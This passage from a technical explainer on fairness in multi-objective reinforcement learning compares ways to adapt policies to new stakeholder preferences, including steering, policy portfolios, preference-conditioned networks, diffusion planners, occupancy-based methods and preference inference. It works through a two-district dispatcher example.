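Palattuparambil and colleagues solve this by changing the preference network's temperature during the episode. The system keeps a running score g of how well the agent has followed the preference so far. In the navigation task, the temperature is

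T = max(1, 10/(1 + e^(−g)))

The temperature T is 1 when the agent is behind on the preference (g = −3), 5 at g = 0, and 9.5 at g = 3. If the preference network scores one action 2 points above another, this multiplies the odds of the preferred action in the combined policy by 2.7 at T = 1 but by only 1.1 at T = 9.5, so the preference matters less once the agent has largely met it. With this change, the agent visited the region 1.5 times per episode and always reached the target.

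Steering also worked well in a driving simulation, where the agent's time in the preferred lane rose from 10.9 to 29.9 steps out of 50 and its score fell only from 40.3 to 39.3. In the video game Pong, time in the preferred area rose from 8% to 56%, while the score fell from 0.57 to 0.48.

Like QFair's running totals, the running score lets the system push harder for whatever is behind. A regulator could use feedback in the same way for the dispatcher, by having people score days when it shared above days when it concentrated. The network could then learn to favour sharing without a record of each district's return, but the people scoring would still have to know how each district fared. This approach, like PREFINE, suits expected welfare better than welfare of expected returns, because people score one episode at a time.

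The evidence has limits that matter for fairness. A program simulated the human feedback by counting how often each trajectory met the preference, so the scores contained no mistakes or disagreements. The method needs trajectories from the original training, which a customer who rents a policy may not have. A lane preference is also simpler than a fairness preference, which requires balancing several people's returns.

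### Does steering favour the status quo?

Cousins and colleagues object that anchoring a fair policy to a reference policy favours the status quo, and steering uses such an anchor by design.

Suppose two cities steer their dispatchers with λ = 5 and the same critic, which scores sharing 1 point above concentrating. Steering raises how often the dispatcher shares from 50% under the base policy to 99% in the first city, and from 1% to 60% in the second. Residents of the second city have the stronger complaint about the base policy, but their dispatcher still concentrates on 40% of days after steering.

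Some favouritism can remain at any steering strength. Suppose the dispatcher makes one choice per episode, between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) for the two districts. GGF treats the districts impartially, so both actions score 3.33 and the steering rule leaves the base probabilities unchanged. If the base policy always favoured the first district, the steered policy will too. Tossing a coin would give each district an average return of 5, but QFair's scores don't move the policy towards that.

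The main argument for staying close to a validated policy is that it limits harm when the new critic or guidance network might be wrong, because the policy has passed tests that the new component hasn't. Experiments with damaged guidance networks support this. With random guidance, the robots scored 86 on average without the base policy as an anchor and 1,500 with it.

That reply is weaker when the complaint is about how the base policy shares benefits. Validation covers only what the testers measured, and if they measured total trips, their approval is not evidence about the second district. The anchor can also fail to preserve the skills it is meant to protect, as it did with the walker. In Harvest-Regrow, steered PPO kept a high total but gave the worst-off crop 0.03. GGF training gave that crop 52, but its total was 40% lower than the steered policy's.

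An operator can raise λ in stages to reduce the anchor's influence, measuring every stakeholder's return at each stage. No value of λ helps with the choice between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so the operator would have to change the base policy or use a method that scores average returns across episodes.

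## Can a policy be trained so that later preferences are cheap to meet?

Steering has to start from whatever the base policy learned. An engineer who expects preferences to change can instead prepare for a range of them before anyone has stated one. This moves the work to the start, and that work is wasted if nobody asks for a change. The four main ways to prepare are to keep a small set of policies ready, train a policy that takes the preference as an input, learn how often different policies visit each situation, or learn a model of the environment that includes every stakeholder's reward.

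### A small set of policies kept ready

Kim and colleagues study portfolios, which are sets of policies that cover every p-mean from the minimum (p = −∞) to the average (p = 1). Let v*(p) be the highest p-mean welfare that any available policy achieves. A policy is α-approximate for p if its p-mean welfare is at least α × v*(p). A portfolio is α-approximate if it contains such a policy for every p in this range.

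The dispatcher needs very few policies. Under welfare of expected returns, the 1/11 mixture gives both districts 4.55, so its p-mean is 4.55 for every p. No policy scores above 5 at any p, so this mixture alone is a 0.91-approximate portfolio. But the guarantee covers only the welfare score. At p = 1, the mixture scores within 10% of always concentrating, even though the second district gets 4.55 under the mixture and 0 under always concentrating.

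The algorithm works upwards through the values of p. It starts at p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of stakeholders. Below p₀, the p-mean is so close to the minimum that one policy is good enough for all lower values. A line search then finds how far up that policy remains good enough:

1. Set the lower end a to the current p and the upper end b to 1.
2. Stop if the policy's welfare at a is at least α × v*(b). A p-mean never falls as p rises, so this single comparison covers every value between a and b.
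3. Otherwise, solve for the best policy at the midpoint of a and b. If the current policy's welfare at a is at least √α times the best at the midpoint, move a up to the midpoint. If not, move b down to it. Return to step 2.

The best policy at the final b joins the portfolio, and the search repeats from there until it reaches p = 1.

For the dispatcher with α = 0.95, the search starts at p₀ = −13.5, where the best policy concentrates with probability 0.10 and scores about 4.55. That is below 95% of 5, so the search starts halving the range. The first six midpoints raise the lower end to p = 0.77. At the next midpoint, 0.89, the best score is 4.70, and the upper end moves down. The first policy scores above 95% of 4.70, so it covers everything up to 0.89. The best policy at 0.89 concentrates with probability 0.68, and after one more midpoint the search finds that it covers the rest. Finding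 this two-policy portfolio required solving ten problems.

Kim and colleagues prove that the portfolio's size is at most proportional to

ln κ / ln(1/α)

where κ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. Each new policy starts at a value of p where the best achievable welfare has risen by a factor of at least 1/√α, apart from possibly the last, and the total rise cannot exceed κ. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9, the proof allows just under 90 policies, however many stakeholders there are. It requires every reward to be positive, which rules out the dispatcher's zero even though the algorithm works there.

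A second result concerns warm starts, in which training for one value of p begins from the best policy for another. If π_p is the best policy for p, the welfare it loses at a higher value q is at most

(q − p) × U × H × κ ln κ

where U is the largest reward and H is the number of steps. For rewards between 1 and 2, raising p by 0.1 costs at most 0.28 per step, when every policy earns at least 1 per step. For rewards between 1 and 10, the bound is too loose to be informative unless p changes by less than about 0.04. The experiments did not measure how much training a warm start saves, because they chose among policies that already existed.

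One of those experiments used ARMMAN's records for 2,100 mothers over 12 simulated weeks. The researchers generated 200 reward functions from stated priorities and computed a policy for each. The table shows each portfolio's welfare at its worst value of p, as a share of the best that any of the 200 policies achieved.

| Policies | Problems solved by the full algorithm | Full algorithm | Cheaper heuristic | Random values of p | Random policies |
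|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 7 | 69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

The heuristic solves one problem per policy. It starts with both ends of the range, then repeatedly splits the interval where its policies seem weakest. It has no guarantee, and with three policies it did only slightly better than choosing values of p at random. In a simulated disaster with 12 neighbourhood clusters, its score stayed at 0.92 as the number of policies increased from two to five, while the full algorithm's score rose from 0.90 to 1.00.

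Here, solving a problem meant searching the 200 existing policies, so solving 69 problems took little computation. If each problem had required a fresh training run, the three-policy portfolio would have taken 15 runs, and an operator who expected only two or three changes of preference would have done better to retrain each time. Imperfect training also weakens the guarantee. In a taxi simulation with four routes, a portfolio of eight policies built for α = 0.9 reached only 0.87, which the researchers attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

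Once the portfolio exists, handling a new p requires only comparing a few policies. Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose adjusting the choice among learned policies in this way as users' preferences shift. The guarantee does not cover GGF or a regulator's request that one named district count double. A portfolio might still contain a good policy for either, and an engineer can check by rescoring its policies.

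### One network that takes the preference as an input

Unlike a portfolio, which covers the range of preferences in discrete steps, a single network can cover it continuously if it takes the weights as input. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* builds on an algorithm called Envelope, whose network receives the state and a set of weights and predicts a vector of returns for each action. Envelope then picks the action with the highest weighted sum of returns. The outcome of an action doesn't depend on the weights, so training can reuse each recorded step with many randomly drawn sets of weights.

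The paper's first method replaces the weighted sum with GGF. The second method adds the running totals to the state, and the third also draws actions at random instead of always taking the best one. Over five seeds, all three scored higher on GGF than Envelope and two other multi-policy methods in the otter and abalone problem, a resource-gathering grid, and a simulated shop advertising seven products.

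Only the otter and abalone experiment tested preferences held back from training, with weights of (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Envelope produced lopsided populations, and the GGF methods produced more balanced ones. But GGF always gives its larger weight to the worse-off stakeholder, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) express the same fairness preference, and (0.5, 0.5) is the plain average. The test therefore covered only one preference that favors the worse-off stakeholder, which is weak evidence that the network can follow any weights a regulator might choose.

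The researchers also argue that there is always a fair policy among those optimal for some weighted sum. For the dispatcher, this is true only because concentrating and sharing tie when a unit for the second district counts 1.2 times as much as a unit for the first. Both then score 10, so every mixture of them is optimal, including the 1/11 mixture. An algorithm that keeps one policy for each set of weights could therefore keep a different one. The paper's diagram shows mixtures that are fairer than any deterministic policy, which is the reason for its third method.

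This preparation takes one long training run over the whole range of weights. To meet a new preference, the operator then only has to enter the new weights and test the result. The range of preferences the policy can meet depends on its training data as well as its design. *MODULI*, a paper on policies learned from stored records, reports that real datasets often cover a narrow range of preferences and that existing methods generalise poorly outside it.

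### Separate planners, combined at use

In *TORA*, Li, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) train one planner per objective, without preference weights, and combine the planners when the system acts. Each planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a sequence of future states remains. A separate network computes the actions that lead from one state to the next.

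The researchers first train a reference planner to imitate all the stored data. They then fine-tune a copy of it for each objective, using pairs of trajectories labelled by which one did better on that objective. When the planners are run, each denoising step applies a weighted sum of their outputs.

The justification uses the formula behind the steering rule, with whole plans in place of single actions. Let p₀(τ) be the probability that the reference planner produces plan τ, and Rᵢ(τ) the plan's return for objective i. With β again setting the price of moving away from the reference, the best planner for objective i satisfies

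log pᵢ(τ) = log p₀(τ) + Rᵢ(τ)/β + constant

The best planner for a weighted sum of returns has the same form, with Σ wᵢRᵢ(τ) in place of Rᵢ(τ). Because the weights add up to 1,

log p(τ) = Σ wᵢ log pᵢ(τ) + constant

A diffusion model learns the slope of the log-probability, so the slopes add up with the same weights. The identity is exact for finished plans but approximate for partly denoised plans, where TORA applies it.

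Adding planners' log-probabilities can favor a compromise that each planner alone would rarely choose. In the compromise problem from Cousins and colleagues, the choices are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the compromise (2/3, 2/3). With β = 0.1 and a reference planner that picks each equally often, each stakeholder's planner chooses the compromise only 3% of the time, so alternating between the two would also produce it only 3% of the time. Adding their log-probabilities with equal weights raises its probability to 73%, because it is the only option to which neither planner gives a very low probability. This works only if the stored data contains the compromise.

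Li and colleagues tested TORA on four simulated robots, each with two objectives, such as speed and energy use, under 501 sets of weights. They measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies offers better and more varied trade-offs. Among methods trained without preference weights, TORA scored highest on three robots and nearly tied for first on the fourth. Its scores were close to those of MODULI, which is trained with the weights. In six safety tasks TORA stayed within the safety limit every time, but in one of them its reward was 0.16, while another safe method reached 0.60. The researchers chose the weights for each safety task by trying many, and an operator would have to do the same.

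TORA covers only weighted sums. An operator could approximate GGF by giving the larger weight to whichever stakeholder is behind at each moment, but Li and colleagues did not test this. They also report that the method performs poorly in highly random environments and with discrete actions, and dispatching involves both.

### Why a new weighted sum is immediate and a welfare function isn't

The next preparation stores what policies do, separately from what anyone thinks of it. Let d(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Stakeholder i's expected return is then

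Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a) Rᵢ(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For a weighted sum of stakeholders, the weights can move inside:

Σᵢ wᵢJᵢ = Σ d(s, a) [Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(s, a)]

The term in brackets is an ordinary scalar reward. Changing the weights changes that term but not d, so we can compute the policy's new score without running it again.

Successor features apply this to individual actions. For each action, a network predicts the discounted total of several features. If the features are the stakeholders' rewards, the action-value is the weighted sum of those totals. The dispatcher's two actions have totals of (10, 0) and (4, 5). If the second district counts double, the action-values become 10 and 14 with no further training. In longer problems, the totals hold only if one particular policy makes all the later choices, so they have the same limitation as the steering critic's scores.

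Forward-backward methods train a family of policies from records of states and actions, without any rewards. Each policy has a code z, a short list of numbers. A "forward" network F takes the current state, the action and z, and a "backward" network B takes a possible future state. The product of their outputs estimates how often policy z will visit that future state. Given a new reward R, an engineer multiplies it by B to get a code, z = BR. Training has already made the policy with that code optimal for R.

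The step that moves the weights inside the sum fails for GGF, because its weights depend on who is worse off, and that depends on the policy. Suppose an engineer fixes the weights according to the current ranking to get around this. When the dispatcher always concentrates, the second district is worse off and gets the weight of 2/3. The scalar rewards are then 3.33 for concentrating and 4.67 for sharing, so the dispatcher switches to sharing. Now the first district is worse off, the rewards become 6.67 and 4.33, and the dispatcher switches back to concentrating. Cousins and colleagues show that policy iteration, a standard planning method, oscillates in the same way between two deterministic policies when the objective is the lower of two returns and the discount factor is at least 1/2.

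Scoring a known policy is still easy, since we can compute every Jᵢ from its d and combine them with any welfare function. Finding the best policy is hard when there is no single reward we can optimize to find it.

### Searching a family of randomised policies

Bagatella and colleagues replace the formula for z with a search through their "soft" family of policies, which was trained with an entropy term. The codes lie inside a ball. The policy at the centre chooses actions uniformly at random, and policies become more deterministic towards the surface. For the dispatcher, such a family contains a policy for every probability of concentrating strictly between 0 and 1.

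To meet a new objective, the system draws 1,024 codes, estimates how often each code's policy would visit each state, scores the estimates and keeps the best code. This takes no further training or interaction with the environment. The accuracy of the estimates matters a good deal, as shown by results from a simple test problem in which an agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there. Scores are averages over three seeds, and "extra model" means a separate generative network trained to predict visits.

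| Objective | Standard, extra model | Soft, no extra model | Soft, extra model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted reward | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Explore as widely as possible | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Imitate a randomised agent | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Maximise reward under a constraint | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Perform robustly | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The constraint result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.52. The other results support the main claim that randomised policies help when the objective requires randomisation and do not reduce performance otherwise.

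In larger tests with simulated robots and a maze, the gains were largest when the objective depended on the agent's actions as well as the states it visited. For a walking robot, the entropy over states and actions rose from 9.9 to 18.0, while the entropy over states alone rose from 12.6 to 14.0. That robot showed no clear improvement at matching an expert's states.

None of these tests used a fairness objective. The welfare of expected returns fits the method because it is a function of d. However, the proof that the family contains a near-optimal policy assumes a differentiable objective, and GGF is not differentiable where two returns are equal, as they are at the dispatcher's best mixture. A smoothed version of GGF would satisfy the assumption. Expected welfare would require adding the running totals to the state, because d records average visits, not which visits occurred in the same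 episode.

The preparation requires a large training run, the generative model, and records varied enough to show what unusual policies would do. The family is also narrower in practice than in theory, because the codes are short and the networks are imperfect.

### Planning again from a model

The most general preparation is to learn how the environment works and how it rewards each stakeholder, then plan from scratch whenever the preference changes. Cousins and colleagues prove that this can work even when an adversary may choose a new welfare function at every step. At each step, the learner either takes an exploratory action or outputs a policy, and after it outputs a policy the adversary may move it to any state. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, every policy it outputs is within ε of the best for the current welfare function and its lifetime number of exploratory actions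 stays below a fixed limit.

Their algorithm, Equitable Explicit Explore Exploit (E4), treats a state as unknown until it has tried every action there a set number of times. In an unknown state, it tries the least-used action. In a known state, it heads for an unknown one if it has a reasonable chance of reaching one soon. Otherwise, its model is accurate enough to plan with. The adversary's changes of welfare function don't invalidate the model, because it contains only transitions and vector rewards, which don't depend on that function.

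Planning means solving

maximise W(Σ d(s, a)R₁(s, a), …, Σ d(s, a)R_g(s, a))

over all d(s, a) ≥ 0, subject to one equation for each state s:

Σₐ d(s, a) = p(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

Here g is the number of stakeholders, p(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s|s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in s′, and the last sum runs over all s′ and a′. The equation sets the visits to a state equal to the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. In each state, the policy then takes each action with probability proportional to its d. For a concave W, standard optimisation methods solve this efficiently, and they handle the ranking problem that the single scalar reward could not. For the one-step dispatcher, the solution is d = 1/11 for concentrating and 10/11 for sharing.

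The number of exploratory actions is at most proportional to

|S|² |A| × (x log x)³ × ln(|S| |A| g/δ), with x = λR_max/(ε(1 − γ))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, log is the logarithm to base 1/γ, R_max is the largest reward, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and λ limits how fast welfare can change with the returns. For GGF, λ is 1. Nash welfare falls outside the guarantee because it has no such limit near zero.

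This bound grows slowly with the number of stakeholders but quickly with the number of states. With 100 states, 5 actions, two stakeholders, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 5 trillion actions, ignoring the constant factor. At one action per second, that would take more than 160,000 years. Increasing the number of stakeholders to two million would multiply the bound by only about 2.4. The true requirement may be far lower, and Cousins and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis would reduce the bound. But E4 keeps a separate record for every state, and a city's dispatcher would never see most of its possible states even once. The researchers also say that operators should check whether exploration harms some groups more than others.

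### A stakeholder nobody recorded

These preparations handle new weights on known interests, but sometimes the late request comes from people the designers never considered. Suppose the dispatcher has a third action, a detour, that gives the districts (4, 4). Sharing gives (4, 5), so nobody balancing the two districts would prefer the detour. Then residents of a road between the districts complain about traffic. The detour is worth 5 to them, and the other two actions are worth 0.

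| Action | First district | Second district | Roadside residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Share | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The detour now gives everyone at least 4. Neither policy in the earlier example's portfolio uses it, so the new stakeholder gets zero, even though the portfolio was within 5% of the best for every p. A network trained on the two districts' weights fails for the same reason, and it also has no input that could represent the residents.

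Whether the other preparations still work depends on what the logs contain. If the logs include each vehicle's route, an engineer can work out the traffic on the road and write the residents' reward afterwards. Forward-backward methods then do well, because their training never referred to particular stakeholders. The engineer supplies the new reward and searches again, provided the original data included some detours. A model like E4's needs only one more reward per state and action, and its exploration has already covered the detour regardless of who benefits. TORA needs one more planner, trained on stored trajectories that the engineer has labelled by their effect on the road, but its existing planners do not change. A conditioned network must be retrained with an extra input, though possibly on the old data.

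If the routes are missing, or if the harm is noise that depends on the type of vehicle and nobody logged the type, none of these methods can recover the harm, and someone has to measure it. The transition model, the visit predictions and the reference planner remain useful if the harm depends only on variables already in the state, because a sample of new measurements can then be extended to the old records. If the harm depends on something the state leaves out, the policy can't recognize the next noisy vehicle, even with perfect measurements of past harm. The portfolio has a modest advantage because an operator can run each of its few policies and measure what the residents experience, although in this example every one of them would fail.

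### Showing a preference instead of stating it

People who cannot put numbers on a preference may still recognise behaviour they like. In *An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) start with a policy that takes preference weights as an input, and infer those weights from a few demonstrations. Their method favours weights under which the policy would probably have taken the demonstrated actions and its value estimates fit the demonstrated rewards. The method adjusts only its estimate of the weights, not the policy's parameters.

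On simulated robots with two objectives, the inferred weights tracked the true ones closely, and the method performed as well as methods that were given the true preference. Fine-tuning a policy directly on the same demonstrations worked much worse, and the results stayed clustered around the original behaviour. As few as 16 demonstrations, each a single recorded step, were enough for useful adaptation. When the weight on the safety cost is uncertain, the method deliberately overestimates it, which reduced violations of safety limits. The main drawback in use is the delay while the method fits the weights.

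This would help a manager who can point to good days but can't choose between weights of 0.6 and 0.7. It helps the roadside residents much less, because each demonstration has to include the recorded vector reward, and the method only produces weights on the objectives already in that vector. Given examples of the detour, it would look for the balance between the two districts that fits them best, but no balance fits them well. An engineer who checked the fit as well as the weights might suspect that the demonstrators care about something the system doesn't measure.
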